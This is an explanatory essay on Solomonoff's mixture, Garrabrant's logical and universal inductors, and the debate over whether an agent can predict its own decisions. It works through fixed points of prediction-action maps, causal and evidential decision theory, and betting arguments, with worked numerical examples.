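# Universal inductors and whether an agent can predict its own decisions

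## The question: predicting a choice that depends on the prediction

A universal predictor is an idealised forecaster that learns, from a stream of data, every pattern in some very broad class, typically every pattern that a computer program could produce. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described one that averages over a vast range of possible explanations of the data, giving more weight to the simpler ones. Scott Garrabrant described a different kind, called a "universal inductor", in 2016. Reflective universal inductors, which can include themselves in what they predict, followed in 2025. These predictors are theoretical, and nobody runs them as everyday software. Epistemologists and decision theorists study them because they show what very good prediction would look like if computing time were no obstacle.

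Most of that theory concerns predicting things that the prediction doesn't affect, such as the next digit of a sequence. But when an agent predicts its own next choice, the choice may depend on the prediction. Researchers disagree about whether such a prediction is only a prediction or already part of the decision.

### An argument about a blog post

In December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky described in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* how he keeps his composure while expecting artificial intelligence to end the world. For example, to get out of bed, he turns his attention to the place in his mind that holds his pending movements, puts there an image of himself getting up in a few moments, and lets the image run. He regards the image as a plan, and thinks it feels like a prediction only because the human brain happens to reuse some predictive machinery for sending control signals. He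 is arguing against active inference, a theory from neuroscience on which an agent moves by predicting its own movements and then making the predictions come true. In a comment below the essay, he added that prediction and planning are distinct kinds of cognitive work, regardless of how brains implement them.

One reader agreed with this only for small problems. An agent with three hypotheses and a handful of possible actions can predict what each action would lead to and then pick one. But someone deciding what blog post to write can't go through every possible string of characters, since even thirty yes-or-no choices about the contents allow more than a billion different posts. So the writer thinks about parts that can be combined in many ways, such as including idea X, opening with a certain joke, or addressing readers like Alice or readers like Bob. To judge whether to write for Alice,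 the writer has to predict whether the post will include X. A minute later the writer turns to X itself, and whether to include it becomes something to plan. The reader reported switching between predicting and planning like this all the time, and suspected that other kinds of intelligence would do it too.

Another reader answered that the example contains a loop. Planning decisions depend on predictions about other planning decisions, which depend in turn on the predictions. The same loop arises in deciding what to work on first. A programmer should rework a project's basic data structures now if they will end up building the ambitious version, but just patch what exists if they will settle for the modest one. Yet the early work also changes the programmer's view of which version is worth building. This reader thought the loop might be unavoidable for any intelligence, since predicting oneself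 gets harder as one gets smarter. The first reader took the loop as support for the further idea that "believing in" a project one is helping to create differs in kind from predicting outside events.

### Prediction, decision and expected utility

Yudkowsky wants to protect the distinction between predicting, which is assigning a probability to what will happen, and deciding, which is settling what to do. In *Prediction and Decision*, the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi (2026) separates them by the question each one answers. A player who predicts that she will lose a match has answered the question of whether she will lose, and her reasons are evidence, such as her opponent's strength. A player who decides to throw the match has answered the question of whether to lose, and her reasons are whatever favours losing. Both now expect a loss. Anyone could ask whether either player will lose, but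 only the player herself can ask whether to lose.

The trouble starts when the answer to one question goes into the working for the other, and a few numbers make this easier to see. Suppose a blogger values the four possible posts like this (the figures are invented):

| | X goes in | X stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Written for readers like Alice | 10 | 2 |
| Written for readers like Bob | 4 | 8 |

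An option's expected utility is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Let p be the blogger's probability that X will go in. Writing for Alice has an expected utility of 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p, and writing for Bob has an expected utility of 4p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 4p. The two are equal at p = 1/2, so she should write for Alice if p is higher and for Bob if it is lower. Her choice of whom to write for therefore depends on her prediction of another of her own choices, whether to include X.

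This sum uses the same p for both audiences, and two schools of decision theory disagree about whether it should. Suppose the blogger decided last night whether to include X and has forgotten what she decided. Causal decision theory is the view that she should choose the act with the best causal effects. Nothing she does this morning can change last night's choice, so p is the same whichever audience she picks. With p at 0.3, Alice comes to 4.4 and Bob to 6.8, so she writes for Bob. Evidential decision theory is the view that she should choose the act that would be the best news. Suppose the same habits lie behind both of her choices, so that X is in 90% of the posts she writes for Alice and 10% of those she writes for Bob. Writing for Alice is then good evidence that X is in. With the probabilities adjusted for that evidence, Alice comes to 9.2 and Bob to 7.6, so she writes for Alice. Both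 calculations use a prediction of one of her own acts, but only the second uses her choice of audience as evidence about that act.

### The prediction-action map

The prediction-action map, f, describes this loop. If an agent assigns probability p to an act, f(p) is the probability that the agent then performs it. A fixed point is a value of p for which f(p) = p, meaning that the prediction is still correct after it has influenced the action. The idea comes from *FixDT* (Demski, 2023), which proposes a decision theory built on fixed points. Demski works with probability distributions over everything the agent has beliefs about. The version here covers a single act, which is enough to show three very different situations.

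In the simplest case, the map is constant. Suppose someone gets up at the first alarm on seven days out of ten, whatever she expected the night before. Then f(p) = 0.7 for every p, and the only fixed point is 0.7. If she starts out at 0.9, she will learn from her record to lower her prediction, and lowering it won't change how often she gets up. Demski points out that an ordinary probability distribution amounts to a constant map, since it doesn't allow the belief itself to affect the world.

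An agent with a flat map can still have a decision to make. Hieronymi imagines paying neuroscientists to use a chip in her brain to make sure she decides to go for a walk every morning at 7:30. One cold morning she loses her resolve and decides to stay on the couch. She remains confident that the scientists will somehow change her mind, and at 7:30 she does reconsider and goes. Her map is nearly flat at 1, and she still has to make the decision she confidently predicts.

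Now let the map be a rising step, with f(p) = 1 when p is above 1/2 and f(p) = 0 otherwise. Demski gives the example of a robot whose motor is wired to its own belief about the motor, so that the motor runs only if the robot believes strongly enough that it will. This map has two fixed points, 0 and 1. A robot that starts at 0.6 sees the motor run every time and becomes nearly certain that it will, while a robot that starts at 0.4 never sees it run and becomes nearly certain that it won't. Both end up accurate, and neither ever observes what happens in the other's situation. If the motor instead runs with exactly the probability that the robot assigns, then f(p) = p, so every number from 0 to 1 is a fixed point and accuracy doesn't rule out any prediction.

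The blogger can end up in the robot's position. Suppose she chooses her audience based on her current p, then decides whether to include X to suit that audience. If p is above 1/2, she writes for Alice and X is worth including, but if p is below 1/2, she writes for Bob and X is better left out. Either prediction comes true. One leads to a post worth 10 and the other to a post worth 8, but a rule that scores her only on accuracy gives both full marks.

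In a case this small, she can work out what she would do about X if she wrote for Alice and what she would do if she wrote for Bob. Writing for Alice comes out ahead, 10 to 8, so she writes for Alice and includes X. This is a good reply for anyone who wants to keep planning and prediction separate. But her two answers about X are either predictions of her own later choice or parts of a single plan that covers everything at once. The reader who brought up the blog post thought nobody could compute such a plan once thirty features depend on one another.

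The falling step is the most difficult of the three. Here f(p) = 1 when p is below 1/2 and f(p) = 0 when p is 1/2 or more, so no value of p is a fixed point. A dieter might behave this way if expecting to resist the cake makes her relax and eat it, while expecting to give in alarms her enough to leave it alone. Demski uses a sentence X with the same structure, which states that the agent's probability for X is below 1/2. X is true if the agent assigns it any probability below 1/2, in which case the right probability would have been 1, and false otherwise, in which case it would have been 0. A predictor that has to answer yes or no, and that corrects itself after every mistake, will alternate between the two answers forever.

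The jump at 1/2 causes the failure. If f instead falls in a straight line from 1 at p = 0.49 to 0 at p = 0.51, it has a fixed point at exactly 1/2. Any continuous f has a fixed point, because f(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, so without jumps it must be zero somewhere from p = 0 to p = 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to many acts at once. Demski grants that continuity may look like an arbitrary demand, and suggests that it stands for a limit on how exactly an agent knows its own mind. In the dieter's case, the fixed point is a probability of one half, which is a correct prediction but does not tell her whether she will eat the cake.

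### Two claims that are easy to run together

People who say that prediction and decision should stay apart may mean either of two things.

Separation of roles is the thesis that beliefs should be judged only by their accuracy, and plans by their expected results. Yudkowsky holds this view and describes a firewall between factual questions and the consequences of believing things. The no-self-prediction thesis is stronger. It says that an agent who is deliberating has, or should have, no probabilities for the options it is choosing between. Philosophers usually know it by the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". It has several versions, and one weak version forbids only the probabilities 0 and 1. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Isaac Levi complained that a critic, Rabinowicz, had made him sound too extreme. Levi claimed that unconditional probabilities for one's options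 have no useful role in deliberation, but he thought that showing them to be incoherent required further assumptions. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rejects the thesis, rebuts many of the main arguments for it and proposes several possible uses for such probabilities.

One can accept separation of roles and reject the stronger claim, as Yudkowsky seems to. He refuses to talk himself into a higher probability of getting up than past experience suggests, which makes sense only if past experience suggests some probability. Hieronymi draws a firm line between the two questions but still thinks a person can be certain she will marry her partner before she has decided to. In her view, deciding is pointless when the outcome does not depend on the decision, and such an outcome may be uncertain, like an inherited disease with a 30% chance of developing whatever one does. By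 contrast, *On decision-prediction fixed points* treats a sufficiently good prediction of oneself as equivalent, in the limit, to a decision, because a model that good would reproduce the agent's own thoughts.

A mathematical result about predictors may therefore bear on one claim without affecting the other. A predictor that assigned well-calibrated probabilities to its own acts while choosing among them would refute the claim that such probabilities are impossible. Levi could reply that they serve no useful purpose, and separation of roles would still stand, since accuracy could remain the only standard for them. The rising step does challenge separation, because two predictions would both be accurate there and something else has to select between them. That could be a plan made beforehand, the agent's starting point or a preference for the better outcome, and a defender of separation needs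 it to be the plan.

A universal predictor might solve this problem because its own behaviour, if produced by a computation, is another pattern of the kind it learns. A June 2026 forum post, *Agents as webs of beliefs*, goes further and suggests that Garrabrant's inductors should be able to hold beliefs of the form "if I believe this, it will come true" without paradox.

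## What a universal inductor is

Whether a predictor can learn its own behaviour depends on which patterns it can learn. Solomonoff's mixture and Garrabrant's inductors can learn different ranges of patterns because they work differently.

### Solomonoff's mixture

The mixture predicts a sequence of bits, each of them 0 or 1. Each hypothesis ν gives every finite string x a number ν(x), the probability that the sequence begins with x. The mixture is a weighted sum of these numbers:

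M(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x)

The sum runs over every hypothesis in a very broad class. The weights w(ν) are positive, sum to at most 1, and are larger for hypotheses with shorter descriptions. After observing the bits x, the inductor assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1, where x1 means x followed by a 1. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, which shifts weight toward hypotheses that predicted the past bits well and away from the others.

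An example with three hypotheses shows how it works. Suppose "every bit is 1" has weight 1/2, "the bits alternate, starting with 1" has weight 1/4, and "each bit is a fair coin toss" has weight 1/4 (the figures are invented). The table shows how the weights change as each bit of the string 1010 is observed.

| Bits so far | Every bit is 1 | Alternating | Fair coin | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
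|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 1010 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.97 |

The first 0 eliminates the early favourite. After that, the coin hypothesis loses half its weight relative to the alternating one with every bit.

Solomonoff's class contains all lower semicomputable semimeasures. A semimeasure ν is lower semicomputable if a program can produce increasing lower bounds that converge to ν(x), though there may be no way to tell how close they are. A semimeasure is a probability distribution from which some probability may be missing: ν(x) is at least ν(x0) + ν(x1), and the empty string gets at most 1. The missing probability accounts for programs that get stuck and never print another bit. No general method can identify these programs in advance, so the class allows them.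 The whole class can then be listed by running every program and ignoring any step that would break the semimeasure rule. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) uses a similar list, in the simpler setting of separate objects instead of growing strings, to prove that a weighted sum of the whole class is itself lower semicomputable.

The mixture is universal because it dominates every hypothesis in its class. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that ν dominates μ if there is a constant c > 0 such that ν(x) ≥ c·μ(x) for every finite string x. The mixture M satisfies this with c = w(μ), because M(x) is a sum of nonnegative terms that includes w(μ)·μ(x).

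Dominance is useful because the same constant has to work for strings of every length. In the example, the mixture never gives an opening stretch of the alternating sequence a probability below 1/4, even if the stretch is a million bits long. A forecaster who knew the pattern would give it probability 1. If loss is measured as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability, the mixture's extra loss over the entire infinite sequence is therefore at most log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Each bad prediction adds to this loss, so the mixture can't keep making them. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, describes Solomonoff's central result as the rapid convergence of the mixture's predictions to the true probabilities whenever the source of the data is computable.

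Textbooks variously define the universal predictor as the probability that a universal computer prints x when fed random coin tosses, as the weighted sum above, or as any lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) shows that the coin-toss and weighted-sum definitions give the same predictors, but that some dominant semimeasures are not weighted sums of the whole class.

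No program can compute the mixture exactly. If one could, a second program could work out the mixture's prediction for the next bit, print whichever bit had the lower probability, and repeat this forever. The mixture would give each printed bit a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability of the first n bits would be at most 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0. But a program printed this sequence, so the sequence belongs to the class, and dominance keeps its probability above a fixed positive constant, which is a contradiction. The second program is like the dieter who always does the opposite of what she expects.

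The mixture can predict any computable process but is not computable itself. An agent that consults the mixture before acting is generally not computable either, so Solomonoff's convergence result doesn't cover the agent's predictions of its own actions. The mixture M is in its own list of hypotheses, because it is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, but the agent acts on ratios such as M(x1)/M(x). A program can approach the numerator and denominator from below, but its estimate of the ratio may rise or fall as those approximations improve.

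### Prices for sentences

Solomonoff's mixture also ignores the time and computation that reasoning takes. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses what to believe when computation is limited. Its example is a program that checks whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. Someone could know the program perfectly and still be unsure of its output because they haven't done the calculation. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A true mathematical statement follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, so an ideal Bayesian has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that knows its own program but hasn't yet worked out what it will do has the same kind of uncertainty as the person who hasn't calculated the digit.

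The reasoner treats probabilities as prices. Each sentence φ has a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if false. On day n the reasoner posts a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, and has to buy or sell at that price. A "deductive process" announces proven sentences over time. For example, on day n it might announce every sentence that has a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers).

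A trader is a program that produces a strategy for each day. The strategy names finitely many sentences and gives a formula for how many shares of each to buy or sell, based on the prices up to and including that day's. The formulas must be continuous, so a tiny change in price can't cause a sudden jump in the order. An efficient trader produces its strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

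Garrabrant and colleagues give this example of one day's trade:

| Sentence | Price | Order | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | $0.90 | buy 4 | −$3.60 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | $0.05 | sell 3 | +$0.15 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | $0.98 | sell 1 | +$0.98 |

The trader pays $2.47 in total. Once the deductive process outputs 1 + 1 = 2, the holdings are worth $3 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and $4 if it is false, for a profit of $0.53 or $1.53. Before then, worlds in which 1 + 1 = 2 is false also count, and the trader could owe $4 on the shares it sold, for a loss of $6.47. The trader's plausible net worth covers every value its holdings would have in worlds the process hasn't yet ruled out.

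A trader exploits the market if its plausible net worth never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks only a limited sum before the sentence appears among the theorems, and gains 50 cents every day after that. A trader can also profit from sentences that never pay out. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but settle neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5, and after "φ or ψ" appears they are worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

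The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploit the market. A computable sequence of prices that meets this condition is a logical inductor over the deductive process. The criterion relaxes an older standard of rationality, which requires that nobody be able to offer you a set of bets that you would accept and are certain to lose money on. Only someone who knew every logical truth could meet the older standard. The logical induction criterion allows a reasoner to overlook a logical truth as long as no efficient program can keep making money from the oversight.

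This one condition forces a logical inductor to learn a lot. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can't prove this in general. For each input n, the only way to prove that the output is 0, 1 or 2 may be to run the program, which could take far longer than n days. A logical inductor still learns to give that claim a probability close to 1 by day n. Otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying such claims at low prices and waiting for the proofs. If no efficient method predicts very late digits of π, the inductor also learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that such a digit is a 7.

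### How the algorithm sets the prices

Traders respond to today's prices, so the reasoner has to account for their response when it sets those prices. The prediction-action map has the same circularity, and discontinuities cause the same problem here. A trader that bought a sentence below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above would trade at every price, so Garrabrant and colleagues require strategies to be continuous.

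The first part of the algorithm handles a single trader. It takes the current price of each sentence, adds the number of shares the trader would buy at that price, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A fixed point is a set of prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged. For example, suppose a trader buys 3 − 5p shares of a sentence at price p, where a negative number means selling. The adjusted price is 3 − 4p, so the fixed point is 0.6, where the trader buys nothing. If a trader buys one share at any price, the fixed point is 1, and it pays $1 for something that can't be worth more. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point for any finite number of sentences at once. At the fixed point, the trader either leaves a sentence alone, buys it at $1 or sells it at $0, so it can't profit in any world. The exact fixed point may not be a fraction, so the algorithm searches through fractions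 until it finds prices at which the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, which adds up to at most $1 over all days.

The next part of the algorithm keeps each trader within a budget of b dollars. If a trader's order could push its losses past b dollars in some plausible world, the algorithm scales the order down. A trader that would never cross the limit trades as before.

Finally, the algorithm merges all efficient traders into one. It lists every pair of a program and a time limit, and treats a program that overruns its limit as placing no order that day. Trader number k joins on day k. The merged trader includes one copy of trader k for each budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and scales that copy's orders by 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, so all the copies together can lose at most $2. If any efficient trader could make unlimited profits, the merged trader would receive a fixed fraction of them and lose at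 most $2 on everything else, so its profits would be unlimited too. But each day's prices are a near-fixed point for the merged trader, which keeps its total gain below $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

The algorithm weights trading strategies much as Solomonoff's mixture weights hypotheses. Unlike the mixture, it is computable, but it is far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can compute in general how many days a provable sentence needs before its price comes within a given distance of $1. Nothing in the algorithm directs computation towards the questions that a decision depends on.

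### Garrabrant's definition

In 2016, after the paper on logical induction came out, Garrabrant recast the idea in terms of bit strings. A universal inductor is an infinite sequence P₁, P₂, P₃, … of probability distributions over infinite bit strings that meets two conditions:

1. A program can compute Pₙ(σ) from n and σ, where σ is any finite string and Pₙ(σ) is the probability that the infinite string begins with σ.
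2. Take a simple logical language whose nth basic sentence is "the nth bit is 1", and whose other sentences combine these with "and", "or" and "not". Each Pₙ gives every such sentence a probability. The resulting sequence of probabilities must be a logical inductor over the empty deductive process, which never announces anything.

The logical-inductor condition implies the computability condition, but Garrabrant states them separately for emphasis. A construction much like the one above shows that universal inductors exist.

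Even with an empty deductive process, traders can profit from price changes between days and from buying long shots that are too cheap. But every bit string remains a possible world in their accounts, because the process never rules any out. The prices on a single day also never contradict one another, because each Pₙ is a proper probability distribution.

The price of each sentence converges. Suppose the price of some sentence kept dropping below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high. It would never hold more than one share, and it would gain at least 20 cents each cycle, forever. So such swings must eventually stop, and each Pₙ(σ) approaches a limit P∞(σ). These limits form a probability distribution.

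A trader with $1 can spend 50 cents on a sentence when its price drops below 1/2, 25 cents when it drops below 1/4, and so on, getting at least one share each time. If the price fell to 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for its dollar, and the sentence could still be true. So the price of a sentence can't fall to 0 unless the sentence contradicts itself. In particular, every finite string has a positive probability in the limit. A more careful argument shows that P∞ dominates the universal semimeasure: for some constant C > 0, P∞(σ) > C·M(σ) for every finite string σ. The limit of a universal inductor can therefore learn anything Solomonoff's mixture can, with a bounded amount of extra surprise.

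M, however, does not dominate P∞. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a short version of the original paper, gives the example of strings that encode a completion of Peano arithmetic. A completion labels every sentence of arithmetic true or false without contradicting the axioms. P∞ gives the set of these strings positive probability, while M gives it probability 0. If M gave the set positive probability, a program could use M to generate a completion at random with some chance of success, which is impossible. This argument does not apply to P∞, because a program's estimates can converge to P∞'s values but cannot do so by only increasing, as they can for M.

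P∞ is therefore no more computable than M. But each day's Pₙ is computable, so a program can still calculate that day's prediction and do the opposite. P∞ still gives the resulting sequence a positive probability, because a program printed it, and later distributions come to predict it correctly. The theorems on self-knowledge address the separate problem of what the inductor should believe on the day itself.

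A universal inductor is called "universal" because conditioning it on the output of any consistent deductive process gives a logical inductor over that process. To get a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic, one assigns a bit to each basic sentence of arithmetic and, on day n, conditions Pₙ on everything that the deductive process for Peano arithmetic has announced so far. Conditioning the same Pₙ on the axioms of set theory gives an inductor for set theory.

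This needs proof because a theory may have infinitely many axioms. If P∞ treated the axioms as independent and gave each one even odds, the probability that all of them held would be 0, and conditioning on them would be undefined. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can list a set of sentences, and the set is consistent with a logical inductor's axioms, the inductor's limit gives a positive probability to all of them being true together. The universal semimeasure does not do this for Peano arithmetic, so the method doesn't work with Solomonoff's mixture.

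### Conditional probabilities on the day of the decision

Garrabrant points out two main differences between universal inductors and ordinary logical inductors. A universal inductor is a probability distribution on every day, while an ordinary logical inductor only has to become one in the limit. A universal inductor also starts with no axioms and takes them on by conditioning, instead of being tied to a particular deductive process as an ordinary one is.

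A universal inductor's beliefs form a probability distribution every day, which matters most for conditional probabilities. The conditional probability of φ given ψ is the probability of "φ and ψ" divided by the probability of ψ. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the original formalism might give "φ and ψ" a probability of 0.12 on day 17 and ψ a probability of only 0.01, making the conditional probability 1,200%. They therefore cap conditional probabilities at 1. In a universal inductor, "φ and ψ" can't be more probable than ψ, because every string on which both sentences are true is also one on which ψ is true.

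Suppose the blogger used a universal inductor. Let the first bit be 1 if she writes for Alice, and the second be 1 if she includes idea X. If today's distribution gives 0.45 to 11, 0.05 to 10, 0.05 to 01 and 0.45 to 00, then the probability of X is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 given Alice and 0.1 given Bob. An evidential decision theorist needs these conditional probabilities, and the blogger can use them today. With capped prices from an ordinary logical inductor, X and not-X could both have conditional probability 1 given Alice. Her expected utility from writing for Alice would then be 10 + 2 = 12, which is more than the utility of the best post she could write. An ordinary inductor would eventually remove the contradiction, but she has to choose her audience before then.

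Garrabrant hoped to use universal inductors to build an "updateless" decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen takes up a related task and sketches a series of agents, each of which uses a universal inductor to choose a single action and learns from what earlier agents did.

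The definition ensures that conditional probabilities make sense on the day of the decision, but not that they are any good by then. A theorem in the original paper shows that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so one could replace the prices on day 23 with nonsense and still satisfy the criterion.

*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes another limitation. In the proposal, an agent groups possible worlds by the policy it follows in them and picks the policy with the highest conditional expected utility. This fails because a universal inductor represents uncertainty about which theory is true, not about what a computation will output. A well-developed inductor's probabilities reflect the digits of π even if nobody has told it the axioms of arithmetic. A string that follows π for a long time and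 then departs from it is more complex than π, so it gets much less probability. This makes it hard to use the inductor to consider a world in which a late digit is different. An agent's choice is also the output of a computation, so a late enough distribution may give little probability to the option the agent doesn't take.

### How much the definition leaves open

Any two versions of Solomonoff's mixture dominate each other. Each is lower semicomputable, so each is a component of the other, and the surprisals they assign to any string differ by at most a constant. Garrabrant asked whether the same is true of universal inductors, meaning that for any two of them, with limits P∞ and P′∞, there is a constant ε > 0 such that P′∞(σ) > ε·P∞(σ) for every finite string σ. The argument for Solomonoff's mixture doesn't carry over, because these limits are not lower semicomputable. If the answer is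 no, one universal inductor's surprisal could exceed another's by an amount that grows without bound. Nobody appears to have published an answer.

Later work shows how varied the limits can be. For any probability distribution over infinite strings, any finite set of events that each depend on finitely many bits, and any margin of error, some universal inductor has a limit that matches the distribution on all those events to within the margin. The proof adds one trader with a very large budget to the algorithm. This trader buys an event whenever its price is below a chosen target and sells it whenever the price is above, which drives the price to the target in the limit. So one universal inductor can converge to probability 0.99 that the first bit is 1, while another converges to 0.01. Neither is wrong, because the empty deductive process gives no information about that bit. If the bit records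 something an agent will do, the definition alone allows nearly any probability for it. This matters for Demski's robot because its starting belief determines whether its motor ever runs.

The match can't extend to all events at once. Some infinite strings are so irregular that no program can work out their bits, even by revising its guesses forever. Every universal inductor gives such a string probability 0 in the limit, so no limit is close to a distribution that gives it probability 1. Garrabrant's question falls between these results because it concerns infinitely many finite strings at once, and a match on finitely many events can't settle it.

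Sam Eisenstat asked whether the average of two logical inductors over the same deductive process is always a logical inductor, and *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* gives a counterexample. It uses an infinite series of sentences on which one inductor's prices approach 50 cents. The other inductor has to withstand slower and more powerful traders, which have time to work out whether each sentence is true, so its prices approach $1 for true sentences and $0 for false ones. The average price is about 75 cents for the true sentences and 25 cents for the false ones, so a trader can buy when the price is near 75 cents, sell when it is near 25 cents, and make about 25 cents each time. In the comments, a reader noted that the set of limits isn't closed under averaging either, since two different limits have uncountably many weighted averages and there are only countably many inductors.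 The comments left open whether averages with simple fractional weights are always limits.

A logical inductor built to withstand polynomial-time traders also contains one that withstands much stronger traders. *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* considers only the prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, with day 2^(2ⁿ) as the nth in the series. Those prices form a logical inductor that withstands even traders whose running time grows exponentially with n. If an exponential-time trader could exploit them, a polynomial-time trader could copy its orders on those days and do nothing on the others, because by day 2^(2ⁿ) it has enough time. The converse fails, because the prices can be good on the chosen days and bad on the days between. One universal inductor therefore contains inductors for every consistent theory and for much stronger traders, and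 using only its prices on the chosen days gives a stronger predictor.

The criterion also restricts how an inductor reaches its limit. A market that posted the same distribution every day would fail the criterion, even if that distribution were the limit P∞ of a universal inductor. For each length m, there are 2ᵐ strings, so at least one has a probability of 1/2ᵐ or less. A trader could work through the list of all finite strings, selling yesterday's shares each day and spending $1 on the next string. For each m, at least one of its purchases would be worth 2ᵐ dollars or more if the string came true. The trader's plausible net worth would therefore be unbounded, though it never risked more than $1, and the criterion rules this out.

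Some readers took this as a sign that the criterion is too strict. In a forum discussion of logical induction, one commenter replied that a weaker criterion could allow constant prices, but that this would make no difference to the methods worth having, because any pricing method that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original. The commenter was recalling an unpublished proof, mostly by Eisenstat, so this result is less secure than the others. The argument for considering only such methods doesn't depend on the proof. A market designed for a single deductive process can do well by having the answers written into it, which is foreknowledge rather than induction, so the criterion is interesting only for methods that work for any deductive process. "Universal" here describes the method rather than naming Garrabrant's sequences of distributions, though those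 sequences also provide such a method through conditioning. Similarly, in self-prediction, a predictor built for one particular agent could have that agent's choices written into it, while a universal inductor would have to learn them.

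## The case for keeping prediction and decision apart

A universal inductor could learn an agent's habits as it learns any other pattern. But several writers think that forecasting a choice is not part of making it, and some doubt that an agent should have any forecast of the choice it is making.

### Plans that feel like predictions

Under Yudkowsky's strict firewall, someone who needs a good thing to happen should make a plan, not adopt a belief. A reader commenting on his essay suggested a compromise, which was to think and act on the expectation of staying sane, because that is the most constructive way to face the situation, while admitting that one can't be certain. Yudkowsky answered that this breaches the firewall just as badly. The reader was still choosing an expectation for its benefits, and an expectation chosen that way is a poor guide to what is likely.

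As evidence that prediction and planning can be separated, he cites Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. It worked out which positions various sequences of moves would lead to, scored those positions, and played the move with the best result. It never moved a piece by expecting the piece to move, so a capable planner can do without the self-fulfilling predictions of active inference. Deep Blue accounted for its own later moves by assuming that it would pick the highest-scoring move each time. That is closer to planning than to forecasting from past behaviour, and a defender of separation would want the blogger to treat idea X the same way. This is fairly easy in chess because the rules determine every legal move. The example shows that separation is possible, but not that it would be practical for a post with thirty features.

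Yudkowsky compares the brain's use of predictive machinery for control to the body's use of superoxide, a dangerously reactive by-product of metabolism, as a signalling chemical. He thinks evolution reused what was available in both cases, and he sees no deep principle in the result.

Yudkowsky calls the mind's image of what the body is about to do a pseudo-prediction. The image partly adjusts to experience, so someone who has stayed in bed every morning will tend to have an image of staying in bed. But the body carries out whatever image is there, so the image is a controller, like the dial on a thermostat. A dial set to 20 degrees in a 15-degree room isn't mistaken, because its setting makes the heating come on. When Yudkowsky replaces the image of staying in bed with one of getting up, he is likewise changing a setting rather than revising a belief.

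He also uses this to explain why self-fulfilling beliefs sometimes work. People who convince themselves that their beliefs come true may overwrite the image as a side effect, and then they do get up. He thinks they could have changed the image without the false belief. Some reactions don't depend on such an image. A hand on a hot stove hurts because nerves carry the signal directly, whatever the person expected.

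Yudkowsky splits one variable in the prediction-action map into a stored image, s, and a belief, p. If the action depends only on s, then for any given s the map from p to the action is flat, and evidence can settle what p should be. Demski's robot lacks this separation because its belief also runs the motor. The weak point is human psychology, because if believing something can overwrite the image, as Yudkowsky grants, then p affects s and the map isn't flat. For people, then, separation is partly advice about how to manage one's mind, and Yudkowsky expects few readers to have the skill to follow it.

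### Betting on one's own choice

Yudkowsky lets a person keep an honest probability of getting up. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that people should not assign any probabilities to the options they are choosing between, and Levi agreed. Both relied on a traditional way of measuring belief through bets. Suppose a bet pays $200 if it rains, and someone would be equally willing to buy or sell it for $90. Her betting rate is 90/200, so her probability of rain is 0.45. If the payout doubles, her price should double too.

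This fails when the bet is about her own choice. Suppose a diner values white wine at $10 and red at $6, and someone offers her bets that pay out if she orders red. A bet that adds more than $4 to the value of red makes red the better order, so she can take the bet, order red and collect. The first two bets in the table come from *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, where Rabinowicz reconstructs Spohn's argument. The other two are invented.

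| Price | Payout | Price ÷ payout | Net gain | Red with the bet | Does she take it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $15 | 0.67 | $5 | $11 | yes |
| $4 | $6 | 0.67 | $2 | $8 | no |
| $95 | $100 | 0.95 | $5 | $11 | yes |
| $1 | $4 | 0.25 | $3 | $9 | no |

The diner accepts one bet and rejects another at the same odds. She also pays $95 for a chance at $100 but won't pay $1 for a chance at $4. Someone who thought red had a probability of one half, and couldn't affect the outcome, would refuse the $95 bet and take the $1 bet. Only the net gain matters to the diner, so her bets reveal no probability for red.

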